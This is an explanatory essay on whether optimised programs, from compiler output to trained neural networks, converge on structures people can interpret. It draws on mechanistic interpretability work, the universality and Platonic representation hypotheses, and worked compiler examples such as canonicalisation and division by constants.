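# Whether optimised programs converge on computational structures that people can interpret

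## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

An optimised program is one that an automatic process has rewritten, found by search or adjusted to reduce some quantity, such as its running time, its size, the number of multiplications it performs or the number of errors it makes on a set of examples. Compilers, search procedures, artificial evolution and neural network training all produce such programs. Nobody writes the final program line by line, so anyone who wants to know how it works has to study it afterwards.

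The claim is that optimisation pressure, meaning the selection of programs for low scores on a stated measure, tends to produce structures people already know, such as a standard algorithm, a common data layout or a habitual code pattern. If so, an analyst can expect to find textbook material in an unfamiliar program. "Computational structure" means how a program does its task (its algorithm, its representation of data and its parts), as distinct from what it outputs.

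### Programs, compilers and neural networks

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, using named variables and commands that people can read. Processors cannot run source code directly, so a program called a compiler translates it into machine code, and the resulting file is called a binary. Machine code is a sequence of numbers that encode very small operations, such as copying a value into a register (a storage slot inside the processor), adding two registers, or jumping to another place in the sequence if the result was zero. Assembly language represents the same sequence with short words in place of the numbers. Compilation usually removes comments and most names.

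Most compilers also optimise by replacing a literal translation with more efficient code that gives the same results. If the source multiplies a whole number by eight, the compiler can shift its binary digits three places to the left, which has the same effect and is faster on many processors. If a line computes a value that nothing uses, the compiler drops the line. Someone who reads the binary therefore sees neither the programmer's text nor a faithful copy of its steps.

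A neural network is also a program, though no person writes its instructions. In the simplest kind, the input is a list of numbers x, and each layer turns one list into the next by the rule

h = max(0, Wx + b)

where W is a table of numbers, the weights, b is a list of further adjustable numbers, and the maximum applies to each entry separately. Each entry of h is the activation of one neuron. The weights start out random. Training runs the network on examples, sums up its errors in a single number, the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is gradient descent, and training repeats it thousands or millions of times. People choose the arrangement of the layers (the architecture), the examples and the loss. Training sets the weights.

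The comparison between weights and machine code comes from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse engineer neural networks. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) likens the weights to "the compiled assembly instructions" of a program. Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, works the parallel out piece by piece:

| Ordinary program | Neural network |
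|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters (the weights) |
| Processor, virtual machine or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state, memory | Activations of a layer |
| Variable, memory location | Neuron, or a weighted combination of neurons |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |

The parallel helps to explain how anyone could understand a network. The number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so nobody can learn what an image classifier does by trying every input. Engineers can't try every input to many ordinary programs either, since a function of two 64-bit numbers already has 2¹²⁸ of them, yet they understand plenty of such functions. Olah argues that they can do this because the code describes the behaviour without growing exponentially itself, and that a network's weights are likewise a finite description.

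An instruction that adds five to a memory location means little until one knows what the location holds, just as a weight means little until one knows what the neurons it connects respond to. A reverse engineer has to divide memory into variables without names to go by. Hardware makes this easier because processors operate on whole bytes, so related bits tend to sit together. Olah sees a similar effect in layers that apply the maximum to each neuron separately, which makes each neuron more likely to represent one thing, although many neurons still respond to several unrelated things.

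The parallel is weaker in one respect than the table suggests. A person wrote the source code for most binaries, so a familiar algorithm in a binary may be there because the programmer chose it. Weights have no source code, so a familiar algorithm in them must come from the training data, the architecture and the loss. Finding one in weights is therefore stronger evidence for the claim than finding one in a binary.

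### Three claims

The idea that optimised programs converge on structures people can interpret runs three claims together:

- **Convergence:** independent optimisation runs, or different optimisation methods, arrive at the same computational structure.
- **Familiarity:** engineers or mathematicians had described that structure before the optimiser produced it.
- **Usefulness:** an analyst who recognises the structure understands the program sooner or better.

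Any of these can hold without the others. A hundred training runs might all produce the same method, but one that no textbook contains. Or half might produce one textbook method and half another. Every result would then be familiar, but nobody could have said in advance which method to look for. A binary might also contain a textbook algorithm scattered so widely across its instructions that recognising it takes longer than working out the code from scratch.

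A structure is interpretable if a person can describe it in a form much shorter than the program and still predict what the program will do, including on new inputs. A structure can meet this test without being familiar. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in an image classifier that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth areas on the other, apparently as a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not anticipated these neurons and at first found them confusing, but the explanation fits in a sentence.

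### When two programs have the same structure

Convergence and familiarity both presuppose some way to tell whether two structures are the same. This is harder than it sounds.

Insertion sort and mergesort both sort every list correctly, so comparing their outputs cannot tell them apart, but their internal steps differ a great deal. Given the list 5, 2, 4, 1, insertion sort goes from left to right and moves each number back to its place among those already in order, giving 2, 5, 4, 1, then 2, 4, 5, 1, then 1, 2, 4, 5. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half (giving 2, 5 and 1, 4) and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. For a thousand items, insertion sort may need 499,500 comparisons (n(n − 1)/2 for n items) and mergesort roughly 10,000 (about n log₂ n).

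Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places algorithms on a middle level, between programs and the functions they compute. Two students who each write a mergesort have written two programs but one algorithm, while a classmate who uses a different sorting method has written another algorithm for the same function. Yanofsky treats two programs as one algorithm if they differ only in minor ways, for example in the order of two unrelated steps, or in whether the last round of a loop happens inside the loop or just after it. He concedes that the choice of such rules is subjective, but he fixes the two extremes, in which either every program is its own algorithm or all programs with the same outputs are one algorithm. Doubrovinski (2025), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, rejects both extremes, because the first would separate two programs that differ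 only by a comment and the second would group an efficient method with brute-force search.

Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that there is no correct line somewhere in between. In one of their examples, a teacher sorts N exam papers by dividing them into stacks of at least s and fewer than 2s papers, sorting each stack by insertion and then merging the stacks in pairs. With s = 1, this is mergesort. Once 2s exceeds N, there is only one stack, and the method is insertion sort. Each small change in s looks like an implementation detail, but enough of them turn one algorithm into the other. Where to draw the line also depends on purpose. A programmer of small devices may count two programs as different because one needs more memory, while a programmer of large machines ignores the difference.

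Whether two programs count as the same can depend on the level of description. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has a version that subtracts repeatedly and a version that divides and keeps the remainder. Described this way, the two versions take different steps. But on a Turing machine (a minimal theoretical model of a computer) that writes numbers as rows of strokes, the most natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so any difference disappears, as Blass and colleagues point out. Two optimised programs may therefore look alike because optimisation made them converge, or only because the language used to describe them can't express the difference.

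Doubrovinski replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance. Consider rewriting rules that leave the outputs of every program unchanged, whichever program one applies them to. The complexity K(s) of a rule s is, roughly, the length of the shortest program that carries it out. A chain of such rules leads from program i to program j, and the distance is the complexity of the most complex rule in the best chain:

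d(i, j) = min over chains s₁, …, sₙ from i to j of max K(sₘ)

Programs that differ only by a comment are close together, because adding a comment takes only short rules. But for every computable function and any chosen bound, there are two programs for that function that lie further apart than the bound. The definition is precise, but Doubrovinski also gives a theorem that, for any function defined on infinitely many inputs, no algorithm can estimate the distance even roughly. In practice, researchers have to choose a level of description and a list of differences to ignore, and report both choices.

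The differences on that list are mostly relabellings. If one exchanges two interchangeable registers throughout a binary, nothing of interest changes. Networks have a similar freedom, which *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* describes as an obstacle for every project that analyses weights directly: one can swap two neurons inside a network, along with their weights, without changing its behaviour. In symbols, if P is a matrix that reorders the neurons,

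W₂ max(0, W₁x) = (W₂P⁻¹) max(0, PW₁x)

because the maximum acts on each entry separately and the order of the entries makes no difference to it. Ten neurons can stand in 3,628,800 orders, all of which give the same computation. Put a rotation in place of P and the equation generally fails, since a rotation mixes the neurons before the maximum acts on them.

Other parts of a network do permit rotations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, gives the example of the residual stream, the running list of numbers that the layers of a language model read from and add to. No operation there acts on individual entries separately, so a rotation preserves the computation if the surrounding weights are changed to match. Programs that differ only by a fixed relabelling of this kind are equivalent up to symmetry, and a researcher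 who does not allow for this can count one solution as millions of different ones.

### The universality hypothesis

The standard wording of the convergence claim for neural networks comes from Olah and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020 as one of three deliberately speculative claims: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." In the other two claims, a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve at a certain angle, that corresponds to a neuron or a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. One circuit, for example, combines detectors for eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog-head detector.

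Later authors do not all define the universality hypothesis the same way. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, state it for similar networks trained on similar data, which is much narrower than "across models and tasks". They write that without universality, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because every network could have its own procedures for the same task. Olah and colleagues, however, thought the study of circuits could continue without it. In their view, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features if universality held in its strongest sense, but would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society if it mostly failed. Olah and colleagues' position seems better, since a person can analyse a single program without knowing whether any other program resembles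 it.

Barez and colleagues distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. Weak universality is the claim that separately trained models converge on the same algorithms or recurring patterns of computation, even if they encode them differently. Strong universality is the claim that the internal representations themselves converge towards a shared form. For example, two mergesorts match in the weak sense but not the strong one if one keeps its list in adjacent memory cells and the other links scattered cells with pointers. Barez and colleagues consider the weak version better supported. Under either version, the shared algorithm or representation could be one that nobody had thought of.

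### What would count as evidence

The basic experiment for testing convergence is to run the optimiser many times, independently, and compare the results after removing symmetries. Runs that differ only in their random starting point provide a weaker test than runs that also differ in method or architecture. Researchers have to compare the structures themselves. Olah and colleagues warn that detectors for fur texture and dog bodies could be highly correlated across images and still be importantly different features. They would want researchers to characterise particular features, find them in many models, and show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each.

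For tasks that are small or mathematical enough, a stronger method is to count the distinct optima. If there is only one optimal program up to symmetry, every optimiser that reaches the minimum must find it. If there are thousands, optimality alone cannot explain why separate runs agree, and researchers have to look for another cause, such as a shared starting point or a search method that favours some solutions.

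Testing whether a structure is familiar requires comparing it with structures published before the optimiser ran. The catalogue of those structures should also be fixed in advance, because someone who searches all of computer science for a resemblance after seeing the result will probably find one. The structure's origin matters too, because if a compiler's developers wrote a pattern into its list of improvements, finding that pattern in the output is not evidence about optimisation pressure.

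Whether these structures are useful depends on whether they help people, so the direct evidence is how many unfamiliar programs analysts explain correctly, and how fast, when a known structure is present and when it is not. Judging whether an explanation is correct requires a separate test. Sawant and Krejčí describe reverse engineering as a cycle in which researchers decompose a network, describe what the parts do and validate the description against the network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues propose a demanding form of validation, in which someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They also built a version of their curve detectors by setting all the weights by hand, following their own account of the algorithm, and found that it closely mimicked the original. Such tests matter most when a program looks familiar, because an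 analyst who has matched it to the wrong textbook algorithm may see no reason to keep looking.

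## Arguments for and against expecting familiar structures

Optimisers rarely score programs for readability, so any argument that their output will look familiar has to start from the criteria they do use. Proponents argue that programs that do well on those criteria also tend to be familiar. Opponents either reject this or accept it only for some criteria and some levels of capability.

### Few cheap solutions

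Suppose a program has to compute x⁸ using only multiplication. Three multiplications are enough, but only if every step is a squaring (x², x⁴, x⁸). A search for the fewest multiplications must therefore end at repeated squaring, which is also the method textbooks teach. If most tasks were like this, with one best solution and the same objective for engineers and optimisers, optimised programs would converge on familiar structures.

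Computing x¹⁵ is already a problem for the argument. The textbook version of repeated squaring computes x², x³, x⁶, x⁷, x¹⁴, x¹⁵, which takes six multiplications. Five are enough, using either x², x³, x⁶, x¹², x¹⁵ or x², x³, x⁵, x¹⁰, x¹⁵, and there are other sequences of the same length. So the program with the fewest multiplications is neither unique nor the one most programmers would write. However, mathematicians study such sequences under the name of addition chains, so a reader who knew about these would still find the answer familiar.

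A task with many equally efficient programs that work in different ways would count against the argument for expecting familiar structures. Slightly less efficient programs matter too, because most optimisers stop before reaching the most efficient one. The number of such programs depends on the task, so nobody can settle it in general.

The argument also depends on human engineers having tried to minimise the same quantities as the optimiser, which is only partly true. Engineers have always wanted fast, small programs, but they also want programs that are quick to write, easy to debug and easy for colleagues to change. A method that saves two per cent of the running time and takes a week to explain is unlikely to get into a textbook. None of these further requirements constrain an automatic search. One should therefore expect familiar results mainly where engineers have already worked hard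 to minimise the same quantity. If an optimiser beat the best published programs even there, using a method unlike any of theirs, that expectation would also seem too strong.

### What reuse costs

Programs written by people consist of parts, such as routines that the rest of the program calls. Optimised programs might have parts too, because sharing a routine saves space. Suppose a program uses the same ten-instruction routine in five places. Copying it out each time takes 50 instructions. Storing it once, with a return instruction at the end and a call instruction in each of the five places, takes 10 + 1 + 5 = 16. But each use then executes two extra instructions, the call and the return.

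| | Routine copied out | Routine shared |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions stored | 50 | 16 |
| Instructions executed if each place runs once | 50 | 60 |

Copying a routine of n instructions into k places takes nk instructions, while sharing one copy takes n + k + 1, so sharing is shorter whenever (n − 1)(k − 1) > 2. For a routine needed twice, sharing takes more instructions than copying if the routine has two instructions (five against four), but fewer if it has four (seven against eight).

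Optimising for small size therefore favours reuse, while optimising for speed can favour copying. If the five places that use the routine sit inside a loop that runs a million times, sharing it saves 34 stored instructions but adds ten million executed ones. Copying also lets an optimiser trim each copy to its surroundings, for instance by leaving out a check for zero where the number can't be zero. On real processors, however, shorter code may run faster because it fits better into the fastest memory.

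In the simplest neural networks, an input passes through each layer once and there is no call instruction, so a procedure needed at two depths has to be present in the weights twice. Later neurons can still share results, since any number of them can take input from the same edge detector.

Even where reuse shortens a program, the shared parts may not be the ones a person would have chosen. Suppose the same three instructions appear in five places, and in each place the first two finish one operation while the third begins another. Sharing them cuts fifteen instructions to nine, but the resulting routine has no purpose of its own for an analyst to find. The saving explains why a small program would have parts, but not why those parts begin and end where they do. If programs selected for size contained mostly fragments of this kind, that would show that reuse does little to make their structure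 familiar.

### Simple programs and new inputs

Another argument is based on the fact that trained networks often work on inputs that were not in their training data. If the training examples are a hundred numbers, each paired with its double, a table with a hundred entries fits them perfectly but gives no output for any other number. The rule "add the number to itself" also fits them, is much shorter, and works for every number.

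The link between shortness and success on new inputs has a precise form. Write programs as strings of bits, in a language fixed before anyone sees the examples. Fewer than 2ᴸ⁺¹ programs have at most L bits. A program that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs gets n independently drawn examples all right with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. The probability that any such bad program of at most L bits fits every example is therefore less than

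2ᴸ⁺¹ (1 − ε)ⁿ

With L = 100, ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this comes to less than one in a quadrillion, so a 100-bit program that fits a thousand examples is almost certain to be right on at least 90 per cent of new inputs drawn the same way. With L = 1,000, the bound is far above 1, so it gives no assurance.

One appealing but inconclusive argument for expecting familiar structures is that networks succeed on new inputs, so they must have found short programs, and short programs are the kind people write down as algorithms. On this view, deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis, a search for simple programs that explain the data.

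There are two gaps in this reasoning. The bound shows that short programs generalise, but long ones may too. It also depends only on how many programs are short, so it would hold equally well in a language whose short programs no person could follow. Success on new inputs may be evidence that a network has found something compact in some encoding, but it doesn't show whether that encoding resembles those people use.

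The argument also needs training to favour simple programs, even though the loss does not include program length. There is some reason to think training does favour them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that models trained on randomised data may memorise it without ever learning to generalise. A network can therefore have enough capacity to memorise its data and still find a general solution when the data contain one, so something other than limited capacity must favour that solution.

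The solutions that deep networks are biased towards may not be ones a reader would judge simple. Huh (2024), in *Parsimonious Principles of Deep Neural Networks*, measures simplicity by rank, roughly the number of independent directions needed to describe a relationship. In one experiment, Huh trained networks of different depths to reproduce linear functions of rank 1, 4, 16, 32 and 64. The shallow networks reached zero training loss. The deeper ones did worse as their depth and the rank of the function increased, and the effect persisted across a wide range of training settings.

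This is good evidence that deep networks lean towards low rank, but low rank is neither necessary nor sufficient for a function to be readable. The function that copies 64 numbers unchanged is easy to describe, yet it has rank 64, the highest possible for a list of that length. A function of rank 1 might combine the same 64 numbers with weights that no one can interpret.

The strongest evidence against the simplicity argument would be a network that does well on new inputs, for a task with a known short algorithm, but contains a large collection of partial rules instead of that algorithm.

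### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Simplicity is also part of a broader argument for why networks might converge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks trained on different data, for different objectives, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like the shadows, and networks trained on either recover the same underlying world.

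Huh and colleagues define a representation as a function f that turns each input into a list of numbers. They compare representations by how similar each one makes every pair of inputs, measured by the inner product ⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ (the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two lists). Two networks agree if the same pairs are similar in both, even if the numbers themselves are very different.

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence:

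- **Multitask scaling:** fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possibilities.
- **Capacity:** if a best representation exists, larger networks are more likely to be able to express it or come close to it.
- **Simplicity bias:** deep networks tend towards simple fits to the data, and larger networks do so more strongly.

The multitask premise is nearly a logical truth, since adding a requirement can never enlarge the set of solutions. But a smaller set may still contain many solutions that don't resemble one another. Greater capacity can work against convergence, because a larger network can also express more of the odd ways to fit the same data. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and use the simplicity bias to explain why a billion-parameter model would not settle on an overcomplicated representation of its own. Much of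 the argument for convergence therefore depends on the simplicity bias and on what kind of simplicity it favours.

They also work out one idealised case in which convergence is exact. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each kind of observation, such as a picture or a caption, corresponds one-to-one with the events. Networks learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. For a family of such networks, under mild conditions, the loss is lowest when

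⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

where P(a) is how often a occurs overall and P(a | b) is how often it occurs near b. If forks make up one observation in a hundred overall but one in two near a knife, the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm about 3.9. One-to-one relabelling leaves these probabilities alone, so a network trained on pictures and a network trained on captions end up with the same table of similarities.

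This is a uniqueness result, though Huh and colleagues offer it as only one candidate for what networks converge on. The table determines the lists of numbers up to rotation and reflection, which is equivalence up to symmetry, but not how the layers compute them. Two networks could produce the same similarities through steps as different as those of insertion sort and mergesort, so even a perfect match would not amount to convergence on a computational structure.

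A representation that models share need not be familiar to people. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is still no consensus on what object the representations converge to, so a catalogue of known structures is of little use in looking for it.

Huh and colleagues list several limits to their own argument. Observations lose information, and it is hard to see how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". Systems built for a single purpose may do better with shortcuts that no other system shares. AI researchers also often try to imitate human reasoning and use similar hardware, so some of the resemblance between models may come from their designers' choices.

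The hypothesis would be less plausible if general-purpose models became less alike as they became more capable. So far, agreement between language and vision models has risen with capability, but only to a score of 0.16 out of 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that convergence beyond local neighbourhoods of similar inputs remains an open question.

### Costs that leave out the reader

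The simplest objection to expecting familiar structures is that the optimisation objective doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the program. This alone doesn't rule them out. Gravity doesn't depend on whether people can understand its results either, yet the planets' orbits are close to ellipses, which Greek geometers had described long before Kepler needed them. But the objection does show that familiarity has to arise as a by-product of something else, and there are specific reasons why it might not.

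One argument against expecting familiar structures is that optimisation can fuse steps that people keep apart. Suppose a program converts a Celsius temperature x to Fahrenheit, y = 1.8x + 32, and then computes a heating setting, z = 0.5y − 10. An optimiser can replace both lines with z = 0.9x + 6. The new line is shorter, faster and easy to read, and the program is interpretable because this formula predicts its behaviour exactly. But the program no longer computes the Fahrenheit temperature, so an analyst looking for that conversion would not find it. Nor could the analyst infer it from 0.9 and 6, because infinitely many pairs of steps combine to give those two numbers.

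Another reason is that several programs can tie for shortest, just as several sequences of multiplications can compute x¹⁵ in the fewest steps. Textbooks will contain at most some of these programs. Which programs are shortest also depends on the instructions available. If a new instruction does in one step what used to take four, a different method may become the shortest.

An interpretable program needs a description much shorter than itself, but any exact description could also serve as a program, given an interpreter for its language. A program that is already as short as possible therefore can't have a much shorter description unless the interpreter, or the reader, supplies a good deal of knowledge. For example, "Sort the list by mergesort" is five words, but it only helps readers who already know mergesort. So familiarity matters more the further a program is optimised for size. Trained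 networks and ordinary binaries are probably much longer than they could be, but the problem also arises in milder forms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who link understanding closely to compression, concede that a zip file is not obviously easier to understand than the data it compresses.

A more practical objection is that gradient descent works well partly because it leaves a neural network free to form its own internal concepts, so there is no guarantee that those concepts will be simple in human terms. Researchers can add a penalty to the loss that favours a readable property, such as having few neurons active at once, but a weak penalty may leave the network about as messy as before, and a strong one may ruin its performance.

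This objection has its own premise, that the readable solution differs from the efficient one. A penalty does harm only where it pushes against the structure that the task calls for. If it matched that structure, it would narrow the search and could even reduce the computation needed for training. People who expect familiar structures should therefore expect some readability constraints to have little effect on performance or the computation needed. It would be strong evidence for their view if networks trained under such constraints matched unconstrained ones on hard tasks, using the same amount of computation. If every useful constraint continued to reduce performance substantially or require much more computation, that would suggest that efficient solutions have different structures.

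### Explanatory optimism

These objections threaten an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They compare the concepts a model uses with the concepts people have. Some of the model's concepts will be new to people, who may still be able to learn them with effort or a good explanation. Alien concepts are those that affect what the model does but that people can't understand even with help.

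The Principle of Explanatory Optimism is a conjecture that rules out such concepts, or nearly so. It applies to any intelligence that has implicit explanatory knowledge, meaning knowledge contained in the way it works, and that belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In the strong form, people can understand everything that matters to how such an intelligence behaves. In the weak form, they can understand most of its important behaviour. An explanatory complexity class would be something like a level of difficulty, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave its definition to future work. They model the conjecture on the result that any universal computer can simulate any other. People might likewise be able to follow any mind in their class, given enough time, good explanations and tools to make up for limited memory.

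They think mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weak form of the principle because the field aims to explain to people, step by step, what happens inside a network. If researchers couldn't understand most of a model's concepts, it isn't clear how the work could proceed. They think a convincing refutation should lead researchers to consider working on something else. They acknowledge that they offer no argument that the principle is true.

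A field's need for an assumption is not evidence that the assumption is true. The need may also be smaller than Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest. An engineer who wants to know why a network fails on one kind of input can leave most of the network unexplained. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose, which supports this point.

The strong form is also very hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure to understand on too little time or the wrong tools. A fair test would fix the time and tools in advance. Researchers could identify activation patterns whose removal damages a network's performance, then test whether trained analysts can learn to predict when those patterns will occur on new inputs. Persistent failure on the patterns that account for most of the performance would count against the weak form. Success would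 support the weak form but would not be evidence that the structures are familiar, since the analysts might have had to learn every concept from scratch.

### Olah's curve

Whether a network's concepts are familiar may depend on how capable the network is. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, describes Olah's conjecture as a curve of interpretability against model strength.

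The interpretability curve starts high because very simple models are easy to read. Linear regression, for example, produces one coefficient per input. The curve falls as models get larger. Olah's explanation is that middling models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they use confused ones that only roughly match them. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises until somewhere around human-level performance. It then falls again as models move to concepts that are still crisp but increasingly alien.

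Hubinger presents this as his own interpretation, but Olah commented on the post that it was a pretty accurate description of his views at the time. Olah added that during the final fall in interpretability, the concepts might be extremely useful to anyone who could absorb them, but take more and more effort to understand. This is milder than the alien concepts of Ayonrinde and Jaburi, which no amount of effort would make understandable. Hubinger doubts that the final fall is inevitable, and suggests that it may reflect the limits of an unaided human reader. With help from AI systems, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

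The evidence for the middle of the curve was thin. Hubinger's post gives the example that InceptionV1, an image classifier, is more interpretable than AlexNet, an earlier and weaker one. In a later review under the post, Daniel Filan was not persuaded by the evidence from image classifiers. He argued that their concepts appear close to human ones, but that it is hard to reason confidently about a concept without knowing how the network constructs it. He added that easily understood concepts may still be hard to recover. For example, people easily understand many of each other's concepts, but neuroscientists can't work out the details of those concepts from the wiring of a brain.

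Filan's second point seems to me more serious for anyone hoping to use familiar structures, because it would apply even if Olah were right about the concepts.

 A crisp concept that an analyst can't locate in the weights is no help in reading them.

The curve, including its final decline, is compatible with the Platonic representation hypothesis, because very strong models could keep growing more like one another while growing less like the structures people already know. To test the curve, researchers would have to give analysts the same time and tools on a series of increasingly strong models, and score how well their explanations predict behaviour on new inputs. The middle of the curve would be wrong if scores only fell as models grew stronger, and so would its end if scores kept rising well past human performance.

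## How compilers turn different source programs into the same code

Open-source compilers are a good first case because anyone can read their optimisation rules. If two different source programs compile to the same machine code, a developer can find out which rules led to the identical output.

In *You can't fool the optimiser* (2025), the C++ developer Matt Godbolt compiled four odd ways of adding two unsigned numbers (whole numbers that can't be negative) for an ARM processor. One used a loop, and another called itself repeatedly. The compiler turned all four into the same instruction, `add w0, w1, w0`, which adds the contents of registers w0 and w1 and puts the sum in w0. It arrives at this instruction by rewriting each program in several steps, rather than by checking it against a list of strange ways to add.

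### From source code to canonical form

The compiler first translates the source into an intermediate representation, a simpler language between source code and machine code. There, (x + 2) × 3 + 5 becomes three separate operations: an addition, a multiplication and another addition. This translation removes differences in spacing and most differences between kinds of loop command.

Next, the compiler rewrites equivalent patterns into one agreed version, called the canonical form. *LLVM: Canonicalization and target-independence* (2023) explains how this works in LLVM, the compiler components behind Clang, a widely used C and C++ compiler. The expressions (x + 2) × 3 and 3x + 6 each need one addition and one multiplication. LLVM rewrites the first as the second because it can always multiply out a bracket but can't always factor a sum (3x + 5 has no whole-number factor to take out). In the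 example above, this gives 3x + 6 + 5, which LLVM then shortens to 3x + 11.

Developers choose the canonical form that is most convenient for the compiler's later steps, so it may run inefficiently on some processors, or even on all of them. Sometimes the choice is arbitrary and serves only to give later steps one pattern to handle instead of two. LLVM's *Update InstCombine contributor guide* (2025) states a general preference for unsigned operations over signed ones, even where a processor runs the signed ones more efficiently. GCC, another major open-source compiler, puts the constant second in every sum, so 5 + x and x + 5 end up identical. GCC's *Canonicalization of Instructions* explains that this leaves developers with fewer patterns to describe.

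Compilers also recognise common idioms and replace them with faster equivalents. The codes for the letters a to z run from 97 to 122, so a programmer would normally use two comparisons to test whether a character is a lower-case letter. The compiled code in Godbolt's *Inlining* (2025) uses only one. It subtracts 97, keeps the lowest eight bits and checks whether the result is below 26. For a capital A, whose code is 65, the subtraction gives −32, which wraps round to 224 in eight bits and fails the check.

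In instruction selection, the compiler picks machine instructions for a particular processor, and this can undo earlier rewriting. LLVM's canonical form for x + x is a shift of x by one binary place. For x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, LLVM turns the shift back into x + x so that it can use `lea`, an instruction meant for calculating memory addresses. Godbolt explains in *Addressing the adding situation* (2025) that compilers also use `lea` for ordinary sums because it can put the result in a third register and leave both inputs unchanged. So an addition that compiles to `add` on ARM may compile to `lea` on x86.

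### How the recursion disappears

*Study Notes* (2026) reproduces Godbolt's result with a function that returns x if y is 0 and otherwise calls itself with x + 1 and y − 1. To add 1 and 10, it calls itself with 2 and 9, then 3 and 8, until it reaches 11 and 0. Without optimisation, the function compiles to 23 instructions, and every call reserves another 32 bytes of memory. At the common optimisation level -O2, it compiles to two instructions, an addition and a return.

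The function has nothing left to do once the inner call returns, so the compiler can replace the call with a jump back to the start. This turns the function into a loop that adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y while y is not 0. If x and y start at x₀ and y₀, they are x₀ + k and y₀ − k after k iterations. The loop stops when y₀ − k = 0, so k = y₀ and the result is x₀ + y₀. The compiler substitutes this sum for the loop's result and deletes the loop, because nothing now depends on it. LLVM analyses and rewrites code in separate rounds called passes, including one that puts loop counters into canonical form and another that deletes dead loops.

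The second change needs a formula for the loop's result, and many loops don't have a simple one. In *Chasing your tail* (2025), Godbolt compiles a recursive version of Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor. The compiler turns the recursion into a loop but doesn't replace the loop with a formula, so the compiled code still does a division on each pass and is recognisably Euclid's method.

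Godbolt's routines all do very simple things, so they provide little evidence of how often different programs compile to the same code. Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* for programs with one small edit, such as > changed to ≥. Testers make such edits to check whether their tests detect them, but some edits don't change what the program does. Among variants already known to be equivalent to the original, about 30 per cent in C and 54 per cent in Java compiled to the same code as the original.

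Kintis and colleagues required an exact match, so two compiled programs that differed only in swapped registers would count as different. Their figures may therefore understate how often compilers produce code that is the same apart from such differences. But each variant differed from the original by only one edit, and independently written programs would probably match much less often. No compiler could turn all equivalent programs into the same code, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent.

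### Division by three

Some compiled code looks senseless until one knows the trick behind it. For an unsigned 32-bit number x, compilers can replace x / 3 with

(x × 0xAAAAAAAB) >> 33

The constant is 2,863,311,531 written in base 16. Shifting right by 33 places divides by 2³³ (8,589,934,592) and drops the remainder. For x = 100, the product is 286,331,153,100. Dividing this by 2³³ gives about 33.33, and dropping the remainder leaves the correct result, 33.

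The constant works because three times 2,863,311,531 is 2³³ + 1. Multiplying by it and dividing by 2³³ therefore gives

x/3 + x/(3 × 2³³)

Since x is less than 2³², the second term is less than 1/6. The fractional part of x/3 is at most 2/3, so adding the second term never brings the total to the next whole number, and rounding down gives the right answer for every x.

Granlund and Montgomery (1994), in *Division by Invariant Integers using Multiplication*, proved the general rule. For N-bit numbers and a divisor d, multiplying by m and shifting by N + s places is always correct if

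2ᴺ⁺ˢ ≤ m × d ≤ 2ᴺ⁺ˢ + 2ˢ

Here N = 32 and s = 1, so m × d, which is 2³³ + 1, is within the limit of 2³³ + 2. A less precise constant can fail in a way that is easy to miss. *Unsigned Division* in Hacker's Delight considers the multiplier (2³² + 2)/3 with a shift of 32, which is precise enough for signed numbers. For unsigned numbers, it gives the right quotient up to x = 2,147,483,647, but at x = 2,147,483,648 it gives 715,827,883 instead of 715,827,882.

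Compilers do this because division is slow. On AMD's recent Zen 5 processors, a division may take 11 to 19 cycles and a multiplication only 3, according to *Converting an Integer to a Decimal String in Under Two Nanoseconds* (2026).

Code for the same method can look quite different on different processors. Granlund and Montgomery (1994) compiled a routine that converts a number to decimal digits, dividing by 10 for each digit. The code for MIPS, POWER and SPARC processors contained the constant 0xCCCCCCCD, which is (2³⁵ + 2)/10. Multiplication was slow on the Alpha processor, so the compiler built the product from shifts, additions and subtractions, and the constant did not appear. The x86 code in Godbolt's *Multiplying our way out of division* (2025) also contains 0xCCCCCCCD.

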